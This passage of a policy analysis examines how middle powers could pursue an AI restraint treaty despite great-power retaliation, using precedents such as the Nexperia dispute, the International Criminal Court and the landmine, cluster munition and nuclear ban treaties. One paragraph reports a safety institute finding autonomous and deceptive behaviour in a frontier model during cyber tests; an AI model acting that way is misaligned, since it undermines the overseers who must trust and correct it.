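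The order was also hard to sustain. An American company lost its customers, including American ones, while rivals sold comparable models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) uses this difficulty to explain the reversal. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, warns that sudden cut-offs push businesses and governments towards cheaper Chinese models. But the next order might be easier to sustain if companies learn to verify nationality, because Washington could then exclude foreigners without cutting off Americans. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a milder system in which different countries get different versions of the same model. Washington could then punish an early signatory by moving it to a weaker version, which would attract much less attention than a worldwide shutdown.

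Allies cannot plan for this because they do not know the rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had not published its framework for frontier models, and that it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Nexperia and the Netherlands

China's pressure on the Netherlands in 2025 involved much cheaper technology. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by China's Wingtech, makes basic chips that often cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to take the power to block Nexperia's decisions, saying he feared that Europe would lose production and know-how. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive a few days later.

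On 4 October China banned Nexperia from exporting the chips it finished there. The company made many of its silicon wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but packaged about 70% of its chips in China, so the ban stopped most of its deliveries. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda halted a factory in Mexico.

The Dutch government did not resolve the dispute by itself. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed a wider trade truce, after which China began to exempt some shipments. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called this a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in place, and the company's Dutch and Chinese halves kept arguing over wafers and payments.

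The United States was involved from the beginning. It had put Wingtech on an export blacklist in 2024, and court papers showed that American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption. The Netherlands therefore faced both American pressure and Chinese retaliation.

The most worrying part for a coalition is that German and Japanese car companies bore much of the cost of a Dutch decision. Their governments wanted the chips back more than they wanted the Dutch to win. If China retaliated in the same way against a Dutch licence condition on chip machines, the pressure on The Hague to give in might come mainly from Berlin and Tokyo, whose support the coalition would need.

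### American pressure on the Criminal Court's members

The International Criminal Court is the best long-running example of smaller states joining an institution that Washington opposes. Its treaty took effect in July 2002 without the United States. American officials objected mainly that the court could still try Americans for crimes committed on a member's territory.

Congress responded within weeks with the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which barred military aid to many of the court's members and authorised the president to use "all means necessary" to free any American the court detained. The aid ban exempted NATO members and some other close allies. Other members could keep their aid by signing a bilateral agreement not to hand Americans over to the court, which let American diplomats approach each government separately.

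More than 100 governments, many of them members of the International Criminal Court, signed agreements with the United States not to surrender Americans to the court. In July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to 35 countries that had not signed. Brazil, South Africa and Costa Rica were among those that refused, and the political scientist Judith Kelley later found that many of the refusals reflected support for the court or respect for commitments already made. The EU also opposed the agreements. It criticized Romania, then a candidate for membership, for signing one in August 2002, and Romania never ratified it.

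American generals soon complained that the cuts were ending their contacts with Latin American officers and leaving room for China. President Bush began waiving the cuts in 2006, and Congress repealed most of the restrictions by 2008. The campaign obtained many signatures, but the court still grew from about 90 members in mid-2003 to about 125 in 2025.

Later American pressure has targeted individuals. The Trump administration sanctioned the court's prosecutor in 2020, and President Biden lifted the sanctions in 2021. In 2025, after Trump returned to office, the United States sanctioned 11 of the court's judges and prosecutors. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, said he lost his accounts with American companies such as Amazon and PayPal and struggled to use bank cards in Europe. The court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a European alternative.

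An AI treaty body's inspectors and technical staff would be equally exposed. Members could reduce the danger by running the body on computers and payment systems that no single foreign government can switch off, and by promising in advance to protect its employees' salaries and bank accounts. They could also give the United States less reason to attack the body by regulating only sales in their own markets, which would involve a smaller claim over Americans than the court made. Threatening outsiders with sanctions or force would involve a far larger one.

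### How far Washington has shaped British AI policy

American influence on Britain is harder to trace because it can work without any threat. In February 2025 Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, though Britain gave its own reasons. The Guardian reported the same month that ministers had delayed an AI bill, partly to keep Britain attractive to AI companies and to stay in line with the Trump administration. In December 2025 the United States paused a technology partnership with Britain amid trade disagreements, including one over a British tax on large digital companies.

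British ministers have continued to reassure Washington. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that Britain would work with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers on AI security. In the same announcement, she said nobody should see this as weakening relations with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

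Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plans are consistent with the same caution. He chose the G20, where the United States can object to the wording of his Manchester Compact, and he has not proposed a halt. But a prime minister who felt no pressure might do the same because he thought rules without the United States would be useless. The evidence of American influence would be stronger if Burnham dropped or weakened a specific proposal after Washington objected to it.

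### Collective defences

The EU wrote a law for situations like these after China blocked trade with Lithuania in 2021 over the name of a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. The Anti-Coercion Instrument took effect in December 2023. It applies when another country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can then respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts, or export controls.

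The procedure could take more than six months. The European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member states then have about eight to ten weeks to decide whether it counts as coercion. They decide by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU must then try to negotiate before it retaliates. The June order on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, and the law might not have covered it anyway, since Washington was not trying to change a European policy.

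The EU did not use the instrument in its first two years. It came close in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. President Macron called for the EU to activate the instrument, but other governments preferred to talk first. Trump withdrew the threat within days. The possibility of European countermeasures may have helped, but markets had also fallen sharply and NATO's secretary general had offered Trump talks on Arctic security, so the episode is weak evidence of the instrument's effect.

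Legal protection may fail even when governments use it. The EU's blocking statute, an older law, forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. The EU extended it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but large companies such as Total left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. A European cloud company might make the same choice if Washington told it to stop serving an AI treaty body.

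A coalition could also agree to compensate any member that a great power singles out. Suppose retaliation costs a member *H* and membership is worth *V* to it. If the others repay a share *f* of the loss, the member stays when

(1 − *f*)*H* ≤ *V*

With *H* at 10 billion euros and *V* at 2 billion, the others have to repay 80% of the loss, or 8 billion. In a coalition of 20, each would pay about 420 million, well below the value of membership. The scheme fails if the great power hits enough members at once. With four targets, the 16 others would pay 2 billion each, exactly what membership is worth. With five, they would pay about 2.7 billion each and be better off leaving. The figures are invented, but the pattern would hold for others. Compensation protects a coalition well against losing members one at a time but poorly against a general embargo, which would also cost the great power more.

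Middle powers can take several precautions without a treaty. Brookings suggests stockpiling advanced chips, buying from several suplliers, and designing software that can move between cloud providers. It also sees each side's need for the other's technology as a reason for caution. Considerable dependence would remain, however. Noetra, a new Japanese project, is building domestic models for robots and industry, but its planned cluster uses about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so Washington could still interfere with its supply.

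### Rachman's doubts

The columnist Gideon Rachman doubts that projects among middle powers can overcome this dependence. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller nations already depend dangerously on the great powers and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make matters worse. A column on the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz partly agrees. It suggests strengthening existing institutions such as the World Trade Organization, because the United States and China could undermine anything new.

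The International Criminal Court partly answers Rachman's argument, since it was new and survived. But joining the court required very little of most members, and they could replace American military aid more easily than they could replace American AI. Rachman's argument is therefore most serious for agreements, such as an embargo tied to a halt, that would make a great power angry enough to use its strongest tools. It is much weaker against a shared testing standard. If dependence is going to grow, middle powers also have a reason to act soon, or else to choose a strategy that reduces dependence first.

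### Supporting the United States in return for guarantees

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects American companies to develop superintelligence, probably making the United States dominant. It argues that, in something close to the opposite of a coalition against the leader, countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should try to avoid being powerless afterwards by exploiting the United States' need for their help to stay ahead of China.

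Middle powers would support American foreign policy and keep supplying chips. In return, they would insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They could strengthen their position by buying large stakes in AI companies, hosting secure data centres for them, and using so much American AI that cutting them off would hurt the sellers. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought advises them not to build their own frontier models, because catching up looks too hard.

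If the United States still seemed headed for total dominance, middle powers would first demand a pause in AI development. They would also demand that any American superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack or disempower other countries. Forethought admits that such a guarantee would be very hard to verify and might seem insane to Americans, since it would have to survive every later attempt to retrain or replace the system.

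This plan beats signing first only if the United States keeps its promises after it stops needing help, which is doubtful. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI automates most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, so a guarantee would be worth least when middle powers needed it most. Forethought proposes to solve this late in the process with "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal. The United States would probably not accept that, given that it restricts foreigners' use of a chatbot.

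The threat to turn to China is also weak, because the states with the most to sell rely on American protection and Washington could use its export laws to block many of the sales.

A state could combine this strategy with a treaty on testing, especially if American agencies helped to write the tests. Combining it with a halt would be much harder. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* describes how a great power could offer middle powers exclusive access to AI in return for resources and factories, to bind them to its side. Such a deal might forbid members to join any agreement that slowed American companies. Supporting the American lead would also speed up the race that a halt is supposed to stop. A middle power that waited until the last stage to ask for a pause would have the least influence by then.

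### Building a shared frontier model

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who work with the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, think access to someone else's model is not enough. Their example is Mythos 5. Europe was eager to regain access to it, but in July Britain's AI Security Institute found alarming behaviour during cyber tests and said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A customer has no say in how the developer trains out such behaviour or how soon it releases the next model.

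One proposal is for mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", to pool their chips, energy, researchers and data to train frontier models together. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity and engineers, and other members might contribute larger data centres. New distributed training methods make this more practical by letting data centres in several countries work on one training run. But nobody has shown that the newest of these methods work at the scale of the largest models, and pooling would not increase Europe's small supply of compute.

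*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* puts the price at about $500 billion over four years. The six G7 countries other than the United States together produce about $21 trillion a year, so $125 billion a year would be around 0.6% of their output. They could afford that, though finance ministries would have to be persuaded. But $125 billion is less than a fifth of what five American technology companies expect to spend in 2026, and most of it would buy chips whose export Washington can restrict.

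This strategy beats signing first only if the partnership gets close to the frontier and then behaves better than the existing developers. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a multinational partnership would not be safety-minded by default. If it fell behind, its members would be tempted to cut corners, as any other laboratory would, and the race would have one more competitor.

A state could do both, and the two would support each other in one respect: a coalition with a serious frontier programme would have something substantial to give up in a joint halt. Europe's conditional climate offer had little effect because the cuts it held back were so small. The partnership would need to write the offer to halt into its founding agreement, with a promise to stop at the same threshold as the United States and China, since members that had spent $500 billion would otherwise have a strong interest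 in never stopping.

### Specialising and keeping choices open

Chatham House describes four routes for a state that wants more control over its AI. It can specialise in a part of the supply chain, align with one great power, share resources with similar states, or hedge by mixing suppliers. Each route has drawbacks. The United Arab Emirates aligned itself with the United States and got data centres and advanced models, but an aligned state has few options if its partner's priorities change. Hedging, which is Japan's approach, requires buyers skilled enough to make American, European and Chinese products work together, and it may make all the suppliers suspicious. A specialised state has to keep its best companies, which Britain failed to do when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

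Brookings prefers a mixture that it calls "modular sovereignty". Countries would share expensive things such as large training runs and computing centres, and keep control of how they use AI at home. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other areas where buyers care who controls the system as well as what it costs. Public purchasing would pay for much of this. EU public authorities spend roughly 2 trillion euros a year, about 200 times the public money on offer in the EU's tender for large AI data centres. Moving even half a per cent of that would create a market worth 10 billion euros a year.

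Brookings attributes Airbus's success to having one company responsible for building aircraft and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project that Brookings treats as a failure, had a standards association but no product that anyone had to deliver. Brookings therefore proposes giving countries access to shared computers and models only while they keep contributing, and letting a large majority make major decisions so that no single member could block them. An AI treaty could adopt both rules.

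*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) puts less weight on production. It argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

All these strategies deal with dependence. They are better than signing first if a middle power's main danger is losing access to AI, or if somebody else will keep frontier AI safe. They offer no protection against an accident in an American laboratory or an AI-assisted cyberattack from abroad, so a state that takes those dangers seriously would need something more.

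Middle powers should be able to combine these strategies with an early signature fairly easily, and in most cases it would be sensible, since a hospital system that can switch suppliers in a week is harder to threaten. But the two could conflict later. Chatham House and Brookings both count on freely downloadable models as insurance against a cut-off, and a strict restraint agreement might ban publication of the most capable ones. Members would then give up part of that insurance just as they annoyed their main supplier, and would need guaranteed access to some tested model in exchange.

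A government that waits for independence before signing any demanding agreement could also be waiting until the end of the decade. The EU's first giant data centres should open in about mid-2028, and Noetra expects its robotics model around fiscal year 2030.

### Preparing for several futures

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that no single strategy suits every future. The paper, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, sorts possible futures by how fast frontier AI improves and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives.

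In what they call "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. The United States then has the means and the motive to ration its best models, and a middle power's best hope may be to supply something that American AI companies cannot do without. They also describe three other scenarios, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", and find that a position at a supply-chain chokepoint is useful in almost all four. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to gather information and keep their options open.

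They wrote about economic and political survival, but the same two variables also affect the case for signing a restraint agreement.

| Progress | Gap between the best and the cheap models | Damage from an American cut-off | Prospects for an early agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Severe | Few developers to check, but little time to negotiate |
| Fast | Small | Moderate, because substitutes are close | Poor; dangerous models spread before rules can cover them |
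| Slow | Large | Serious, with time to prepare | Best; few developers and time for a treaty |
| Slow | Small | Slight | Time to negotiate, but many developers to include |

An early signature would thus be most useful in two of the futures where retaliation would hurt most, because both the usefulness and the harm result from a few companies having something nobody else has. A signatory would be safest if progress were slow and good substitutes existed, but an agreement would then have to cover many more developers.

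A flexible strategy is better than signing first only if waiting does little harm, which may not be the case. Carnegie itself warns that countries that hold out for total clarity may act too late, and treaties take years to bring into force. A country could sign a staged treaty early and stay flexible, because the treaty's first duties, such as incident reports and shared tests, would be useful in any of the four futures. It would lose that flexibility if it promised to impose an embargo by a fixed date.

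### Starting with a US–China deal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement has the United States and China lead and lets other countries join them. This avoids most of the retaliation problem, because if both great powers wanted limits on training, neither would punish Canada or Singapore for accepting them. The limits would also cover most of the world's compute from the first day.

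The plan beats signing first if the two governments can agree before AI becomes too dangerous to control. So far there is little sign that they can. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, observes that they cannot yet agree on which AI risks are most serious or how to manage them. He thinks a grand bargain may be too ambitious but doing nothing would be worse, and argues that the two can cooperate without trust or consensus. In June 2026 Anthropic repeated its calls for a global pause, which Chatham House describes as unacceptable to the Trump administration. Rachman judges that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed on nothing significant when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

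The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent for great powers going first. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, during the Cold War, and nearly every country later joined. Both powers wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, and both kept their own weapons. Other states accepted this in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a vague promise of disarmament, and many have complained ever since that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the deal. A US–China deal on AI could likewise protect the two leaders' position, with everyone else accepting limits that those two had designed.

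Middle powers can prepare for such a deal instead of waiting for it, as Ireland did in the nuclear case. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began pressing for a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty in 1961. The superpowers took another six years to agree on a draft, and in 1968 they invited Aiken to sign first. Ireland had threatened nobody, so no great power had a reason to punish it.

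## What treaties without the great powers have achieved

The superpowers eventually wrote the treaty that Ireland had asked for. Smaller states have also completed three weapons bans that the United States, Russia and China refused to join, on landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. The landmine ban is the most encouraging precedent for signing early, because the United States followed many of its rules for years without joining, though five members have recently left it. The other two bans changed non-members' behaviour much less.

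### How a ban might influence states outside it

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, spread between states. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once enough governments have agreed, many others follow quickly, often to win their peers' approval. Eventually officials follow the norm out of habit. Finnemore and Sikkink thought the rapid spread rarely starts before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. About 60 governments supported a landmine ban by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December.

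A third of the UN's members is about 64 states, roughly three times as many as signed the September 2026 Call. But Finnemore and Sikkink added that some states are "critical", meaning that the norm's goal is out of reach without them. Their examples were France and Britain, which both made landmines. For a halt to frontier training, the critical states are the United States and China.

In his doctoral thesis, *Norm development without the great powers*, Adam Bower asked whether a treaty can create an influential norm when the most powerful states reject it. He studied the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court, and concluded in a later book on the same cases that both treaties had substantial effects. E-International Relations' *Review* presents the book as a challenge to scholars who assume that great powers and their interests decide whether global rules succeed.

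A ban could affect a state that never signs it in several ways:

- **Stigma.** The government avoids the weapon because using it brings condemnation.
- **Suppliers and finance.** Companies stop making the weapon to keep customers and investors, so a willing buyer finds fewer sellers.
- **Allied armies.** Members' soldiers may not help anyone use the weapon, which complicates joint operations with an outsider that still has it.
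- **Domestic campaigns.** Activists ask their own government why it rejects a rule that most of its allies accept.

An outsider's restraint does not prove that any of these worked. Let *V* be what the weapon is worth to a government and *S* the political cost of using it. The government abstains when

*V* ≤ *S*

An army that considers landmines useless will abstain even if *S* is zero, so the best test is what governments do when *V* rises, as it did for landmines and cluster munitions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

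### Landmine stocks, production and trade

The 1997 treaty bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Members must destroy their stocks within four years. The treaty had 162 parties in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

The Mine Ban Treaty's clearest achievement is getting members to destroy their own landmines. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, an annual report from ICBL-CMC, the campaign that pushed for the ban, finds that 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine missed their destruction deadlines by more than 15 years and still hold about 3.6 million mines between them.

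Most of the apparent fall in mine stocks outside the treaty comes from a change in the figure for China. ICBL-CMC estimated that non-members held about 160 million mines in 1999 and may hold fewer than 50 million now. The earlier total included 110 million for China, but in 2014 China told the campaign that it had fewer than five million. Nobody has shown that China destroyed the other 105 million, or that it ever had them. Without China, the total outside the treaty has fallen only from about 50 million to perhaps 45 million.

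Production of antipersonnel mines has changed more. About 50 countries have made them at some point, and as many as 40 have stopped, including four that never joined the treaty (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). ICBL-CMC still lists 12 producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing mines now. Singapore is on the list because it has not promised to stop for good, although its only known maker, Singapore Technologies Engineering, said in 2015 that it had left the business. Norway's oil fund had excluded the company over landmines in 2002, so if losing investors contributed to its exit, the effect was slow.

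Trade in antipersonnel mines between governments almost disappeared. From its first report in 1999 until 2024, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines never conclusively documented a transfer between states. At least nine states outside the Mine Ban Treaty, including China, India, Russia and the United States, adopted formal export bans. This is the best evidence that the norm against mines influenced states outside the treaty, but the treaty was not the only cause, because the United States stopped exporting in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Mines were also cheap, so exporters gave up little income.

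### The United States and the landmine ban

American negotiators wanted an exception for landmines in South Korea. The other governments refused, so the rule stayed simple, but the United States did not join. American policy on landmines has changed repeatedly since then.

| Year | President | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Signed a temporary export ban, which Congress later extended |
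| 1998 | Clinton | Aimed to join the treaty by 2006 if the army found alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Dropped the aim of joining, but promised to give up mines that stay active indefinitely |
| 2014 | Obama | Banned production, and use outside Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Cancelled Obama's limits |
| 2022 | Biden | Restored most of them |
| 2024 | Biden | Sent mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Ended Biden's limits, according to The Washington Post |

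Until 2024, American use of antipersonnel mines changed less than American policy on them. The only known use between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024 was a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002. Bower's 2020 article on the subject, *Entrapping Gulliver*, takes its title from the giant whom tiny people tie down with many thin ropes.

The mine ban treaty constrained the United States in some member countries but not others. Norway asked the United States to remove the mines it stored there, and American forces did so in 2002, before Norway's treaty deadline. Germany and Japan, also members, decided that mines on American bases were outside their control and let them stay. The treaty therefore affected where the United States kept its mines more than whether it had them. Campaigners and sympathetic senators, especially Patrick Leahy, probably had more influence on American policy, since Leahy had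 written the ban on mine exports in 1992, before the treaty existed.

American restraint on mines ended when Ukraine needed them to slow Russian infantry. In November 2024 President Biden approved a transfer that contradicted his own 2022 policy, and he announced another in December. ICBL-CMC lists at least 29 countries and the EU as having expressed concern, but does not report that any of them imposed a penalty. The restraint had been real, but it had lasted only while mines were worth little to the United States and its partners. In the formula, *S* was above zero but too small to prevent the transfers during a major war.

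### Casualties over time

A landmine ban is meant to protect people, so casualties are the natural measure of its success. The figures below count casualties from mines and other leftover explosives, including many that the treaty does not ban.

| Year | People recorded as killed or injured |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 9,200 |
| 2013 | About 3,500 |
| 2020 | 7,093 |
| 2021 | 5,544 |
| 2022 | 4,709 |
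| 2023 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Casualties fell by more than 60% between 1999 and 2013, and the true decline was probably larger, because record-keeping was worse in the early years. The treaty contributed by pushing members to clear mined land and by making donors more willing to pay for it. The end of several wars, including Angola's in 2002, also helped, and nobody can say precisely how much each factor contributed.

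New wars have since undone more than half of that improvement. Factory-made antipersonnel mines killed or injured 439 people in 2020 and 1,540 in 2024. Improvised mines laid by armed groups killed or injured another 2,077 people in 2024. In 2025 about half of all casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. Myanmar's armed forces have laid mines every year since the campaign began publishing its reports, so nearly three decades of stigma have not stopped a government fighting for survival from using them.

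### Cluster munitions and the transfers to Ukraine

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters many bomblets. Some fail to explode and then act like landmines. *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* counts 111 parties to the 2008 treaty banning these weapons and 12 more states that have signed without ratifying.

Members of the cluster munitions treaty have complied with it well. UN News (2025) reports that only ten countries, all non-members, have used the weapons since the treaty took effect. Eighteen countries have stopped making them, and all except Argentina have joined the treaty. Another 17 still make them or reserve the right to. Government policies show few signs that the treaty has changed the behaviour of non-members. If it had, more of them should have stopped production, as Argentina did.

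The ban on cluster munitions weakened their supply for a while. Textron, the last American maker, announced in August 2016 that it would stop producing them. It blamed falling orders and a political climate that made export approvals hard to get. The Obama administration had held up a delivery to Saudi Arabia that spring after reports of civilian casualties in Yemen. Textron also makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, so it could drop a small, embarrassing product without much harm to its business.

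The United States later found another supplier. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States, and cites signs that the United States plans to resume production itself. Losing a supplier therefore caused the United States some delay and inconvenience, but a country with money could find a replacement.

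The war in Ukraine tested the norm. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). Biden said the Ukrainians were running out of ammunition. His officials had debated the decision for months, and Ukraine promised in writing to record where it used the weapons and not to fire them into cities. The stigma against cluster munitions probably helped to delay the first delivery and attach conditions to it, but did not prevent it.

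America's allies did little to obstruct its transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his country discourages the use of these weapons, and Canada and Spain also objected. Yet the munitions reportedly travelled to Ukraine from a US base in Germany, a member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Article 21 of the convention allows members to fight alongside countries that use cluster munitions, a concession that NATO members had wanted. This removed much of the friction with allies that might have put pressure on the United States.

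The falling military value of cluster munitions explains a good part of the earlier restraint. Western armies were already replacing them with guided weapons that carry a single warhead, partly because unexploded bomblets endangered their own troops. In 2008 the Pentagon planned to give up most of its old stock within ten years, but it abandoned the deadline in 2017. The old stock became important again when artillery did. According to Handicap International, the State Department told Congress in August 2026 that it planned to deliver nearly 50,000 more cluster munitions.

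HI's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users of cluster munitions. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest totals on record, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026).

### The nuclear ban

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the closest precedent for banning something that a few powerful states value highly. It has 101 parties and signatories, none of them nuclear-armed. They make up more than half of the world's states, well above the third that Finnemore and Sikkink thought could lead many others to follow quickly.

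The number of usable nuclear warheads did not fall in the four years after the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world's armed forces had about 9,600 at the start of that period and about the same number at the end. China's total rose from about 350 to at least 600. The weapons lost none of their military value, and keeping them did governments far too little political damage to matter.

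Investors reacted more than governments to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its shares in nuclear weapon makers. Campaigners counted 338 financial institutions with substantial ties to such companies in 2021 and 260 in a report published in early 2025. The treaty probably contributed to this decline, although Norway's oil fund had excluded these companies years before the treaty existed. The effect on the weapons was negligible, since governments pay for them and a company like Lockheed Martin can keep its American orders after a Dutch shareholder sells.

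Military ties to the United States weakened support for the nuclear ban treaty. Sweden voted for the text in 2017. Swedish newspapers then reported that the American defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had warned that signing could damage military cooperation. Sweden announced in 2019 that it would not sign for the time being, and it joined NATO in 2024. Its government gave other reasons, including flaws in the text, but American pressure would have been hard to ignore because Sweden needed the cooperation more than the United States did. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, and it cast the only vote against the treaty.

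### Five countries leave the landmine treaty

The most serious setback for the landmine norm was the withdrawal of five states from the Mine Ban Treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving, citing a growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Two weeks later Finland's government announced that it also intended to leave. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

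Until then, all five had attended the meetings, voted for the yearly UN resolution in support of the ban, and condemned Russia for using mines in Ukraine. Their generals had also seen no need to leave. According to ICBL-CMC, Finland's forces said in 2022 that the mines were not a critical capability. Latvia's commander said in January 2024 that far more efficient weapons existed. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country could be defended without leaving the treaty, about six months before Estonia gave notice of withdrawal.

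Finland is the most revealing case because it gave up weapons it still had a use for. It joined the Mine Ban Treaty only in 2012, long after its neighbours, and destroyed about a million mines that it had kept to defend its long border with Russia. The declining military value of mines cannot fully explain that decision, so the norm against them must have had some influence. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* (FOI), a study by the Swedish defence research institute, finds that Finland reversed the decision mainly because the war in Ukraine changed how it saw Russian strategy and tactics. Finnish and US politics, Finland's economy and its population also contributed. *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) suggests that Finland now wants to buy about as many mines as it destroyed.

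Leaving was also easy, because a member only has to give six months' notice and nobody can penalise it afterwards. At least 22 parties expressed concern, but ICBL-CMC judged the overall reaction "relatively muted". Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, over the objections of at least 47 countries.

The treaty has a rule meant to bind members in wartime, when mines would be most tempting, but it failed the first time it was needed. If a member is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal has to wait until the war is over. Ukraine therefore could not leave, so it told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not allow suspension. ABC News reports that the campaign has since found that Ukraine uses antipersonnel mines.

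The norm against antipersonnel mines has weakened but not collapsed. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined the ban, and the five countries that left all border Russia or are close to it. FOI expects Finland's exit to cause trouble between Finnish and Swedish forces, which work closely together, because Sweden interprets the ban strictly. Either Finland will have to keep its mines out of joint operations or Sweden will have to relax its interpretation. If Sweden does, the exits will have weakened the ban even for a country that stayed. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) describes Europe as planning for antipersonnel mines again.

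Finland's president helped to launch the September Call eight months after Finland left the landmine treaty. This was not hypocritical, but other governments will notice it. A country that sincerely gives up a weapon may take it back when a hostile neighbour uses it effectively. An AI treaty could require two years' notice of withdrawal instead of six months, which would give inspectors and diplomats time to respond, but it could hardly stop a government from leaving if that government believed an enemy was about to gain a decisive advantage.

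### Why frontier AI is a harder case

Landmines suited a ban by smaller states in almost every way, while frontier AI differs on the points that mattered most.

| | Landmines in 1997 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Often a few dollars each, and one defensive tool among many | The main product of some of the world's most valuable companies, and perhaps a military advantage |
| Substitutes | Artillery, sensors, other barriers | Smaller or older models, for some tasks |
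| Holders | Dozens of countries that later joined the ban | Mostly companies in the United States and China |
| Harm | Thousands of visible victims a year, mostly civilians | Some incidents, but the worst dangers are still predictions |
| What a ban would cover | Any mine that a person can set off | A compute or capability threshold that experts dispute |

The landmine treaty's largest certain gain was that its members destroyed 55 million mines. An AI agreement among middle powers would have no equivalent gain, because they do so little frontier training that they could give up. Almost all of the benefit would have to come from influencing non-members, which was the weakest part of the record in all three cases.

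Pressure from investors is unlikely to produce a halt. Textron and Singapore Technologies Engineering could survive without cluster munitions, which were a minor product for them, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and if it sold its holdings in AI companies, other investors would buy them. Physical suppliers could have more effect, because a developer cannot replace an ASML machine as easily as the United States replaced Textron. ASML would stop selling if the Dutch government refused it a licence, but a norm alone would probably not persuade the company to give up its best customers.

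Investors could still have some influence over testing. A fund might refuse to hold shares in a developer that hides serious incidents or releases models without outside tests. The developer could meet the fund's conditions at a modest cost and keep developing AI, much as Textron could stop making cluster munitions and keep making aircraft.

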